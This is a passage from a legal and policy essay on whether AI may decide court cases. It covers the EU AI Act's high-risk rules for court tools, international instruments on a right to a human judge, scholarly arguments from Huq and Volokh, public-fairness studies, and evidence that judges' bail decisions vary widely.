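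The French rule has limits too. It would not help the tenant, since a burn in a worktop has nothing to do with personality. It might not even help the man, because the authorities could argue that a table of missed hearings and old convictions records what he did and doesn't evaluate his personality. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) mentions a different French ban, from 2019, on using analytics to predict how individual judges will rule. That ban protects judges from being profiled and does not restrict the tools they use.

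### What the AI Act requires of court tools

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 states that AI can support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". People often cite the Act as the law that keeps judges human, but recitals create no duties of their own. They explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret its articles. No article of the Act turns this sentence into a prohibition, and the list of banned practices in Article 5 does not include automated judgments. Article 5 does ban tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person. The man's points table predicts missed hearings, so that ban does not cover it.

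The articles instead sort court tools by whether they need heavy safeguards. The Act places its heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, puts in this category AI systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. The annex joins these two tasks with "and".

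Taken literally, that "and" means a tool is high-risk only if it helps with both tasks, so a program that finds and interprets precedents but leaves their application to the judge would not be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) instead treats help with either task as enough, because either can matter a great deal to the decision, even if the tool doesn't recommend an outcome. This seems the more sensible reading, since the outcome often depends on which precedents the judge sees. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's overview, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission presented the draft on 19 May, more than three months late and without a timetable for adoption. Even the final version will not bind anyone, and only the CJEU can settle the question.

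On the Commission's reading, the tenant's draft is clearly high-risk. The Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims, which it considers high-risk without any possible exemption. It takes the same view of a system that analyses a case and drafts only part of the judgment, "in particular the reasoning part". The Rotterdam court's model, which drafted the explanation of the sentence, might well fall into this category, although the judiciary said that the model played no part in the decision.

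A supplier can't avoid the high-risk label by promising that a judge will approve everything the system produces. The Commission points out that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight once a system is labelled high-risk. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rule.

Point 8(a) covers only tools for courts and those who act on their behalf. A court-appointed psychologist who uses AI for her report may be acting on the court's behalf, but one hired by the defence is not. The point also excludes lawyers' own tools and those of bodies such as competition authorities, although it may apply once these bodies' decisions reach a court.

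### Three ways out of the high-risk category

Recital 61 exempts purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments. The European Commission adds software that assigns cases by workload or checks court fees. These exemptions are mostly uncontroversial, but *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of the Commission's AI Act help desk, goes further. For example, the Commission says point 8(a) doesn't cover a program that reconstructs a timeline of events from the evidence in a case, because the program organises the material without evaluating it.

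That distinction is hard to maintain, because a program that builds a timeline has to select which events to include. If it had left out the photograph from the day the tenant moved in, the judge would have seen a burn followed by an invoice, and would have had no reason to look at page 41. Satterthwaite makes a similar point about summaries, which can lead a judge to disregard whatever they omit or play down. The Commission accepts that a tool that selects the key arguments from a transcript could be high-risk, and it is not obvious why selecting the key events should be so different.

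Article 6(3) provides another exception, which the Commission calls the filter. A tool that falls within point 8(a) can still avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Tools that profile people never qualify, which rules out most individual risk scores.

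The Commission applies the filter to programs that sort incoming claims by type, but not to those that recommend whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. It would exempt software that polishes the style of a judge's draft judgment, and a program that compares the draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft appears not to address. Such a program might have caught the missing photograph, but it counts as improving completed human work only if a human wrote the draft.

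Suppliers can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless parts. The Commission gives the example of a program for repetitive cases that extracts facts from a claim, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the ruling. On its own, extracting the facts could qualify as a preparatory task, but the Commission assesses the whole program by its combined effect on the decision.

The provider, however, makes the assessment itself, and no authority has to approve it beforehand. The provider must document its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, kept these duties but reduced the information that providers have to register. So a company that wants to sell to courts is the first to judge whether its product influences their decisions, and it has a financial reason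 to conclude that the product doesn't.

General chatbots present a different problem because a system's classification depends on the use its provider intends. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT as a tool for judges, so the Dutch judge who asked it about solar panels was probably not using a high-risk system. Article 25 partly closes this gap by placing the provider's duties on anyone who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. This might well cover a court that officially adopted a chatbot for drafting judgments. It is much less clear whether the article covers an individual judge who types a question into her browser, which is the use that has caused many of the embarrassments so far.

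### Article 14 and the unread draft

If a court tool is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check other evidence. Article 26 requires the court, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

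These provisions guarantee that judges can override the tool and make its output easier to check, but they don't require a judge to reach her own assessment. The small-claims judge could have used a fully compliant tool, with a page reference for every fact and a warning about over-reliance at the top, and still have looked only at the last page.

Article 14 of the Act requires separate human verification for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislature could have required the same for judgments but did not, so this rule does not provide the ban that the tenant needs. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja reads the Act more broadly, as forbidding any decision based solely on AI output without such verification.

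Article 14 looks more useful to the man at the bail hearing, because his judge can't interpret the words "high risk" correctly without the points and the threshold behind them. But his points table may not be an AI system under the Act. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people, so the Act would not cover a table that officials drew up by hand. It is arguable whether the Act covers a table whose weights came from a regression, as those of the Public Safety Assessment apparently did. The best-established court tools may therefore fall outside the Act because they are so simple.

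Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far public bodies such as courts can be fined, and the authorities that supervise the market may not interfere with judicial work. Neither the fines nor the supervision cancels a judgment, so a tenant who proved that the court had breached Article 26 would still need to use national procedural law to get her 1,200 euros back.

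### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Under the amended *Article 113* of the Act, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include court tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

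Some tools will have longer to comply. If a supplier lawfully puts a single unit of a system on the market or into service before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A drafting tool that one court starts using in November 2027 could therefore be supplied to a hundred others in 2028 under the same exemption. However, the 2024 Act set an outer limit of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Many court tools may also lose the exemption sooner because language models change so often, though the regulation's recitals don't specify how large a change has to be.

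### International texts

The most categorical European statement comes from the Council of the EU, which concluded in October 2020 that a human being must always make a court decision and cannot delegate it to an AI tool, as Strikaitė-Latušinskaja recounts. Council conclusions are political statements by national ministers and have no legal force. In the same month, the European Parliament made a weaker request, asking states to use such technology in justice only when there is detailed evidence that it is reliable and meaningful human review is possible. Under the Parliament's conditions, a machine could decide first and a judge could review the result on request, which the Council's wording rules out.

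The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, issued guidance in its 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems and adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, in 2024. Satterthwaite counted 16 signatories to the treaty in July 2025. States that join must take measures to ensure that AI does not undermine judicial independence or access to justice, and must give people a way to contest decisions that AI has substantially informed. The convention does not regulate judging as such and contains no express right to a human judge.

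Satterthwaite, writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that people have a right to a human judge. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the UN. She bases this right on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds most of the world's states and guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The committee that monitors the covenant treats this guarantee as an absolute right. If her interpretation is correct, the covenant already requires access to a human judge, with no exception for efficiency or small sums. But her interpretation does not bind courts, and the covenant, which dates from 1966, doesn't mention humans in that guarantee.

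Her position on small claims is slightly softer than this suggests, because it leaves room for litigants to freely choose a quick automated answer. She writes that people should not be "required to forfeit" human adjudication, since even a small sum can matter greatly to someone who depends on it.

She also doubts that keeping a human in the loop is enough. Judges cannot look inside some systems to see whether flawed data informed a result, and if they have to repeat the tool's work to check it, the court saves no time. She therefore wants judges to decide whether courts adopt a tool. Italy's law instead leaves it to the Ministry of Justice, for now, to authorise AI in ordinary courts. She recommends that predictive analytics never be a basis for prosecution or detention in criminal cases. Like the French statute, this would restrict what a judge may rely on. It would help the man, who already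 has a human judge, far more than a right to one would.

UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, launched its guidelines for courts, which contain 15 principles, on 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). They are meant for judicial organisations and individual judges. Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a law firm's summary, reports that they rule out delegating judicial functions to AI or letting automated systems decisively influence decisions. The second restriction resembles the CJEU's concern in SCHUFA with scores that play a determining role, and it would cover the tenant's unread draft. But the guidelines are a reference point for national rules, as CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* notes, so the tenant could not enforce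 them. In a UNESCO survey, a strong majority of respondents wanted mandatory rules, while only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued any guidance.

National courts have begun to write their own rules on AI. Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a policy under which humans keep full authority over judicial outcomes, according to CADE Project's *Paraguay adopts AI rules for courts, emphasising human oversight and transparency*. Under Canadian guidelines summarised in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, judges must never delegate their decision-making authority to AI.

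China's Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. Judges may use its output only for reference, remain responsible for the judgment, and can stop using the tool at any time. The opinion is a policy document for the courts, not a statute. The "abnormal judgment warnings" in Chinese courts are in tension with it, because judges who expect trouble for rejecting a suggestion are not fully free to decide.

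| Instrument | Force | What it reserves to people | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Binding on EU states, through national law | Seriously adverse decisions, unless a law with safeguards authorises automation | Remedies and penalties under national law |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 15 | Statute, in force | Interpretation, assessment of evidence, ruling | None specified; ordinary appeal |
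| France, data-protection act, Article 47 | Statute, in force | Bars automated personality evaluation as a foundation for judging behaviour | None specified in the article; ordinary appeal |
| AI Act, recital 61 | Aid to interpretation | The final decision | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding; court tools from 2 December 2027 | Oversight and the power to override | Fines; the judgment stands |
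| Framework Convention on AI | Treaty, binding on states that join | No express reservation; protects judicial independence | A matter between states |
| Satterthwaite's UN report | Expert interpretation of a binding treaty | Access to a human judge | None |
| UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Judicial functions and decisive influence | None |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion, 2022 | Court policy | The judgment and responsibility for it | None specified for the judgment |

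### Orders that no judge has assessed

Courts issued orders by machine long before language models existed. In Germany, a creditor can apply for a payment order, and the Code of Civil Procedure allows courts to process the application automatically. The court doesn't examine whether the debtor owes the money. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go to a judge. If he does nothing, the creditor can obtain an order that bailiffs will enforce.

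EU law allows much the same in cross-border cases. The 2006 regulation on the European order for payment allows a court to examine an application through an automated procedure, and its recitals add that a judge need not carry out the examination. The debtor has 30 days to oppose the order.

Where no official looks at the application, these orders fit the description of an automated judgment. The usual defence is that nobody needs to assess the claim because the debtor's silence settles it, and he can have a judge consider the case by returning a form. This defence is reasonable for a company that ignores an invoice it knows it owes, but weaker for someone who is ill, has moved house or doesn't understand the letter, because he loses without anyone considering his side.

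Full automation of contested cases is much harder to find. Press reports in 2019 described an Estonian plan for a "robot judge" in small claims, but Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied in 2022 that it was developing one. Satterthwaite reports that some states, which she doesn't name, have begun using or considering automated decisions, under a human judge's supervision, for high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints. Whether the judge still decides these cases depends on what supervision involves. She may if she reads each complaint before approving the result, but if she checks only fifty out of a thousand, she isn't deciding the rest.

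The AI Act will treat these arrangements differently depending on the software they use. The Commission lists AI that drafts payment orders as high-risk, even when nobody disputes the debt. A conventional program that only applies rules written by people falls outside the Act, although it may produce the same order.

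## Dignity, accountability and legitimacy as reasons for a human judge

States will let a program issue a payment order when nobody disputes the claim. When somebody disputes it, people expect a judge, partly because they think a judge will get more cases right. That reason would disappear if programs turned out to decide better. But even if the tenant's claim went to a program that read all sixty pages, found the photograph on page 41 and was right as often as the average small-claims judge, there would still be five reasons to want a human judge. First, human-rights treaties may guarantee one. Second, someone has to answer for the judgment. Third, the tenant deserves a listener who can understand what losing would do to her. Fourth, a judge can show mercy. Fifth, a court that relies on a company's software may lose its independence.

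Two American law professors have written the fullest replies. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds none good enough. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that courts should accept a program as a judge if its opinions persuade as well as a human judge's do. Huq's argument is narrower. It concerns decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare, and leaves out many matters that courts now resolve at trial. Volokh's argument extends to the Supreme Court.

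### The word "tribunal"

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights uses nearly the same words. The argument that these articles require a human judge depends on two premises: that the drafters meant a body of people, and that only people can be independent and impartial and give someone a hearing.

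Farooqui (2026), in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human"), defends a right to a human judge but concedes that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights never mentions one. The drafters could take human judges for granted in 1950, but they didn't prohibit AI judges by assuming something nobody had reason to question. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet had to rule on an AI judge. Farooqui's best reply is that the Court already expects judges to genuinely consider the parties' arguments, which he thinks a machine would struggle to do. Whether a machine could meet that standard depends on what considering an argument involves, which the Convention doesn't define.

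For the second premise, Farooqui draws on the legal scholar Marcin Górski, who argues that an algorithmic court would remain a tool of the people who design and control it. Human judges also depend on the governments that appoint and pay them, but secure tenure lets them defy those governments, whereas a program's owner can change how it decides cases. This is a good objection to any program that its owner can change at will, though a state could in principle freeze one version and deny ministers access to it.

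Farooqui also cites two scholars, Zou and Lefley, who interpret Article 6 as requiring a human judge because they think human dignity requires one. Their interpretation relies on the argument from dignity and draws little support from the word "tribunal". In 2021 the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, asked for laws that guarantee a human judge at every stage. It would have had little need to ask if existing treaties clearly guaranteed this.

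Volokh accepts that the American constitution was written for human judges, because it requires judges to take an oath and receive a salary, but he would amend it. Governments could amend the treaties too. The treaties' current wording may stop a court from handing the tenant's case to a program today, but it gives governments no reason to keep that wording.

### Someone to answer for the judgment

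A judgment can send bailiffs to someone's door or keep them in a cell. According to the accountability argument, whoever orders this must be identifiable, able to defend the order, and subject to consequences if they acted badly. A program can't suffer consequences, so a person must decide. When two American federal judges issued orders containing AI errors, a senator could write to each by name and get an answer.

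Judges have only limited accountability. They are generally immune from claims for damages, and a judge can make many wrong decisions without losing her job, as judicial independence requires. Judges often don't give reasons either. Huq mentions rulings on objections to evidence and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. Still, a judge can be removed from office for taking bribes or never opening the files, a sanction that can't be applied to a program.

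Huq also points out that people design every program. They choose the training data, the factors and the goal, so their judgments are built in before the program is used on any case. The designers could answer for the program in general but not for the tenant's case, which none of them considered. Appointing an official to take responsibility for each machine judgment wouldn't help much. The state could punish her for the result, but she could defend it only if she had assessed the case herself, in which case the tenant would have a human judge.

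A government can withdraw a faulty program from every court in a day, while removing a bad judge can take years, so programs may do better than people if accountability means stopping bad decisions. But only a human decision will do if accountability means that someone owes the person who lost an explanation and can give it as her own. This second sense matters most when a court convicts someone, because a conviction expresses blame. Huq himself accepts that machines may be unsuited to decisions whose main purpose is to allocate blame.

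### A listener who can understand

A court can take away a person's home, children or liberty. One argument for a human judge is that respecting her means taking her account of her life seriously, which requires a listener who can grasp what the loss would mean to her. A program processes her words without that understanding, so it might reach the right result and still fail to respect her. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) makes a related argument that people who defend algorithms by listing human failings overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

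Huq thinks "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. He cites a 2011 survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also doubts that people get more respect from a human judge than from a program. In a crowded court, a powerful stranger goes through a defendant's failings in public, sums him up in minutes and may dislike him. An impersonal program would spare him that. Criminal procedure may also be as baffling as any algorithm to a defendant with no legal training.

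This fairly describes many ten-minute bail hearings, but it mainly shows that courts hold bad hearings. It supports using a machine only if courts cannot afford better hearings. Huq's stronger objection is that the wish for a human listener may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. He admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on her taking part as an equal.

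A human judge may not understand the tenant's situation either. One who has owned her house for thirty years may have no idea what 1,200 euros means to the tenant. A better version of the argument relies on the judge being subject to the law herself, rather than on her empathy. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), a journal article against AI judges, cites work by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson on "role-reversible judgement", the idea that those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. The small-claims judge can lose a home, a deposit or a lawsuit. Even if she is cold and impatient, she lives under the rules she applies, while a program does not, however well it writes about eviction.

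### Mercy and the unforeseen case

Legislators write rules for the cases they can imagine. The points table in the bail case, for instance, has no entry for a stay in hospital. A judge can see that a rule doesn't fit a case, or be lenient even when it does. A program that follows rules or past cases supposedly can't do either.

That is true of a points table but much less clearly true of a language model, which can read a letter from the hospital and respond to it. Volokh proposes a blind test. If evaluators find the program's sentences wiser and more compassionate than those of human judges, he sees no reason to mind that the program feels no compassion. The test's weakness is that it can include only situations that somebody thought of. But human judges never take such a test, so it's hard to say whether a judge or a program would handle a new kind of case better.

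Huq objects that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it and it can't be the basis of a right to a human judge. But a right to ask for mercy is different from a right to receive it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, yet he would still lose something if nobody had the power to grant one.

Judges' discretion can also harm defendants. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, as Huq reports, and in some places almost doubled. A defendant's chance of leniency therefore depended more on which judge he got. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew.

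Huq has another objection, which starts from the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman wrongly flagged by an automated background check. She was refused federal housing assistance until an official looked into her case. Most people conclude that everyone should have access to such an official. Huq replies that people with bad claims would also ask for review, that officials couldn't reliably tell good claims from bad ones, and that the state would do more good by spending the money on a better program. He may be right about the overall benefit, but a program that helps next year's defendants does nothing for the man from the bail hearing, who is in a cell now. The state owes him something too, so someone should be able to depart from the table, even if that makes decisions somewhat less consistent.

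### Who shapes the reasoning

The UN's principles on judicial independence, which Satterthwaite quotes, forbid improper influence on judges "from any quarter or for any reason". A company that supplies a legal model can affect rulings through its choice of training data, standing instructions and updates. It may also have a stake in those rulings, if only because large companies are often in court. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's warning that governments and private companies could influence courts through the design and training of such tools.

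Under Article 6, legitimate doubts about a court's impartiality can cause legal trouble even without proof that the court was biased. Stolper (2026), in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks such doubts may arise if a court is unclear about what its AI does or relies on it too heavily. She worries more about AI used as an "expert", which gives an opinion on the whole case, than about AI used as a "court officer", which finds documents and provisions.

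Suppliers have influenced courts before. Stolper recalls that when lawyers began to use legal databases, their pleadings contained more citations and fewer arguments from principle. Volokh adds that examiners can test a program in ways they can't test a judge, such as giving it the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed and having it forget the first version in between. These are good answers up to a point, but a database leaves the judge to read the cases herself, and a test covers only the version of the program that the examiners tested.

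The more serious problem is that a biased model used across a whole country would affect far more cases than a corrupt judge, who affects only her own. Even a slight bias towards landlords would taint thousands of cases, and each ruling might look reasonable on its own.

The risk of company influence is a better reason to give courts control over their tools, whether a person or a program decides the case, than to require a human judge. A judge who works from a company's draft is open to the same influence, and a court that built and controlled its own program would avoid much of the problem without a judge in each case.

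### The case for the machine

Volokh's first principle is to consider a program's output and ignore its method. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, for example, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts then assesses whether the opinions are persuasive, without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program only has to match the average judge, because that is who it would replace. For disputed facts, where a persuasive account may be false, he wants test cases in which the examiners already know the truth.

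Volokh would start by letting the program draft opinions for judges. If they almost never needed to revise its drafts, he would promote it, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner when their work no longer needs checking. But few revisions may not show that the drafts are good, because judges who sign drafts without reading them don't revise them either. The blind contest is better evidence, as long as the panel has the complete file and enough time to study it. A quick reading may not be enough, since the judges who marked the Polish exam rulings found them convincing at first glance.

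Huq wants to judge the system as a whole. Criminal courts accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person, so a mistake doesn't by itself show that the state has wronged anyone. He therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines Article 22 of the GDPR and agrees with Huq that the right to a human decision has failed on every ground, including dignity. Unlike Huq, he would replace it with legal mechanisms that strengthen people's own agency.

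The strongest objection to requiring a human judge is that many people now get no judgment at all. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which 49 per cent of respondents had had a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of those had sought advice. Many tenants would give up 1,800 euros rather than pay a lawyer and wait a year, so if they can't get a judgment from a machine, the landlord keeps the money. It would be odd to defend that outcome as a requirement of the tenants' dignity.

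But the limited time of judges is only one of the things that keep people out of court. Satterthwaite also lists lawyers' fees, a shortage of lawyers in some areas, the difficulty of reaching a court, and procedures that intimidate people. A program that decides cases removes few of these obstacles. One that explains the law to the tenant and helps her fill in the claim might remove several, and a judge could still decide the case. Cheap judgments would also suit those who sue most often. A company with ten thousand small debts to collect may gain more from them than a tenant with one deposit to recover. The access argument is therefore strongest where a backlog of cases is the main obstacle.

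### Two identical judgments

Suppose the tenant's claim leads to two judgments that match word for word. Both discuss the photograph and order the landlord to repay all 1,800 euros. A judge wrote the first after reading the file and reaching that conclusion, while a program generated the second, which took effect without anyone reading it. In *Can judging be automated?*, Axios asks whether anyone should reject such an opinion because of its source. Kerr and Mathen (2014) similarly imagine discovering that America's most senior judge was a machine in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*.

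Volokh thinks the second judgment lacks nothing that matters. Kerr and Mathen, whom he quotes at length, disagree. They argue that a judge follows rules, and that following a rule requires regarding it as binding and sharing the way of life that gives it a point. A machine, they say, never grew up among people who keep and break rules. Volokh answers that the opinion only has to be consistent with the rules. He seems to be right about this pair of judgments, since the law is correct in both and the tenant gets her money.

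If the law requires a tribunal to be human, the second document is not a judgment, just as a flawless ruling forged by a clerk would not be one. But legislators could change the law so that the second document counted as a judgment, without any change to its four pages.

According to the accountability argument, the program's version lacks an author. Both texts state that the burn was there when the tenant moved in. The judge has asserted this and is answerable for it, but nobody has asserted it in the program's version. If the photograph later turned out to be fake, a disciplinary body could ask whether the judge had looked at it properly. Investigators could ask how the program generally handles photographs, but they would find no one who had been careless with this one.

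If both judgments added a sentence about how hard the year has been for the tenant, only the judge could mean it. Volokh concedes in a footnote that words of sympathy may work only if people believe a human being meant them. A letter of condolence loses most of its value once the recipient learns that a program wrote it. The deposit judgment loses much less, because its main purpose is to settle who gets the money. A ten-year prison sentence, or an order that takes a child from a parent, is closer to the letter. Such an order is tolerable partly because another person has faced the one who must bear it and has been prepared to say that it is right.

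A reader cannot judge mercy or independence from the two texts. The difference would appear in other cases, such as one where the tenant filed two days late because her mother had died, or one where the supplier had updated the program the week before. A single matching pair proves little because two deciders that agree on one case may disagree on the next, which is why Volokh's contest uses several cases.

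If the small-claims judge signed the second judgment without reading it, she could be disciplined, but still nobody would have listened to the tenant, thought about leniency or wondered about the supplier's influence. Most of the benefits described in these arguments come from a judge assessing the case herself.

### Consent, appeal and the poorer litigant

One compromise is to let people choose. Volokh would first try AI judges in arbitration, because businesses often care more about time and money than about human empathy. He imagines a consumer group and a business group agreeing on test cases and their correct answers, then approving an AI arbitrator that gives those answers. Consent doesn't remove the supplier's influence, but it answers the argument from respect quite well, since it's no insult to give someone the decision-maker she asked for. It may also satisfy the treaties, because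 the European Court of Human Rights allows parties to waive some of Article 6's guarantees by freely choosing arbitration.

It is difficult to ensure that people consent freely to being judged by an AI program. A landlord can put an AI arbitration clause on page nine of a lease, where the tenant may miss it. A man in a police cell who can have his case decided by a program today or by a judge on Monday will choose the program, whatever he thinks of it. For consent to mean much, the court would have to ask for it after the dispute had begun. It would also have to offer a human judge at the same price and without a much longer wait, and a court that could do this would have less need of the program.

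The other compromise is to let a program decide and a judge hear appeals. Estonia reportedly planned such a system, though its justice ministry later denied it. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes reports that an algorithm would decide claims of up to 7,000 euros from documents the parties uploaded, starting with contract disputes, and that the loser could appeal to a human judge. The right to appeal restores much of what a human judge provides, because someone can listen, depart from the rule and answer for the final result.

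It restores these things only for people who appeal, though, and Huq expects that to depend on wealth, knowledge and social class. He considers a narrower version in which only people just over the threshold may appeal, which would include the man with six points. He rejects it because judges would also release some defendants whom the program had rightly marked as dangerous, and some of those would commit violent crimes. That harm is real, but Huq values the hearing only as a way to correct errors. Anyone who believes that a person deserves a hearing before he goes to prison will accept some errors in order to provide one, as courts already do when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

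An appeal would work best if it were free, if the judge heard the case afresh, and if nobody enforced the program's order in the meantime. The saving would then depend on most losers not appealing, some because they accepted the result and others because they didn't understand the letter.

Courts could easily drift into what Levesque (2024) calls "analog privilege", in which well-off people keep human service and everyone else gets automated approximations. Cases about deposits, bail and unpaid bills are numerous and cheap to automate, and the people involved tend to be poor, while commercial disputes are few and the parties can pay. Volokh's own exception would also reserve human judgment for a minority of cases, since he would allow an all-human council to review the gravest constitutional questions and leave most other cases to the program.

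His reply would presumably be that the poor already get worse justice. They get ten minutes with a tired judge, or no hearing at all, while a program would examine every case equally thoroughly. This is a good reply if the program is as good as a judge. But then wealthy litigants should want it too, and a government could show its confidence by starting with them. Volokh suggests beginning with commercial arbitration, which has the advantage that companies with good lawyers would find the program's faults first. A government that starts with tenants and defendants because their cases seem simple ignores that 1,200 euros can matter much more to them than to a company.

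### What people find fair

Legitimacy also depends on what the public will accept. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, reviews social psychology research that found people more readily obey a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair. Volokh grants that if the public won't accept AI judges, this may be reason enough to reject them, even if the public's view is irrational.

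In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that lay people share the intuition that a day in court means a day before a human judge. Other things being equal, participants rated human judges as fairer than AI ones. The difference had more to do with how accurate and thorough the decision seemed than with whether the litigant had a say or the judge understood her. It narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. Chen and colleagues report that, in some circumstances, participants thought the AI court no less fair than the human one. These findings are a problem for the argument from respect if it rests on public opinion.

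*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on dividing money between people, outside the courts. More than 60 per cent of the participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, yet they rated decisions made by humans more highly. Their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interest and their ideas of fairness. People who agree to an AI judge beforehand may therefore be less happy with its ruling than their consent suggests.

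The newest and largest of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), also covers AI-assisted judgments. In two experiments, a total of 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants saw the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Human review closed the gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

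Participants in such studies only read about a case, and someone who had just lost her own deposit might examine more closely how the judge spent her time. Even so, the result weakens the argument that public opinion favours giving the judge the decisive role. It suggests that people want a human involved but don't much mind what she does. A government could satisfy that wish cheaply by employing people to approve a program's rulings, and the tenant would be no better off than with the unread draft. This wouldn't reassure everyone either, since human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among others.

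## Whether algorithms decide better than judges

If a program were right more often than a judge, insisting on a judge would keep some people in jail who would have come back to court and make others lose cases they deserved to win. This is the main practical argument against giving a human the final say. It assumes that judges make mistakes and disagree with one another, that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes, and that researchers can measure which decisions are better. There is strong evidence that judges err and disagree. Whether algorithms err less depends on the algorithm, and a better decision is hard to define even when the outcome is as simple as a missed court date.

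### Similar cases, different magistrates

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a magistrate can release a defendant on a personal bond or require a secured bond, for which the defendant must put up money. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined 22,361 of these decisions by 21 magistrates. They found that in similar cases the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. They also report that one pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, so the outcome for a 22-year-old like the man accused of burglary could depend on who was on duty.

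The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of cases, so two magistrates refusing at random at that rate would agree about 71 per cent of the time. Agreement of 55 per cent is well below that, which suggests that some magistrates are far more lenient than others, or that the matched cases were unusually hard to decide. Agreement of 76 per cent is only slightly above it, so it doesn't show much consistency either.

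Some of the apparent inconsistency has a good explanation. Manchanda and colleagues could predict most of the magistrates' decisions from a few recorded facts, such as age and previous warrants, but every good model got the same 2 to 33 per cent of decisions wrong, depending on the magistrate. When the researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, every one involved a mistake in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A hospital stay would be one such detail.

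Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even where courts assigned the cases at random. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy: after granting one application, they become more likely to refuse the next, as if luck had to even out. In experiments with invented cases, hindsight and the way a question was framed influenced professional judges. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million US asylum decisions by 441 judges, suggests checking how well one can predict a judge's ruling before she has heard the case. High predictability is a bad sign, though it may only mean that the law gives her little discretion.

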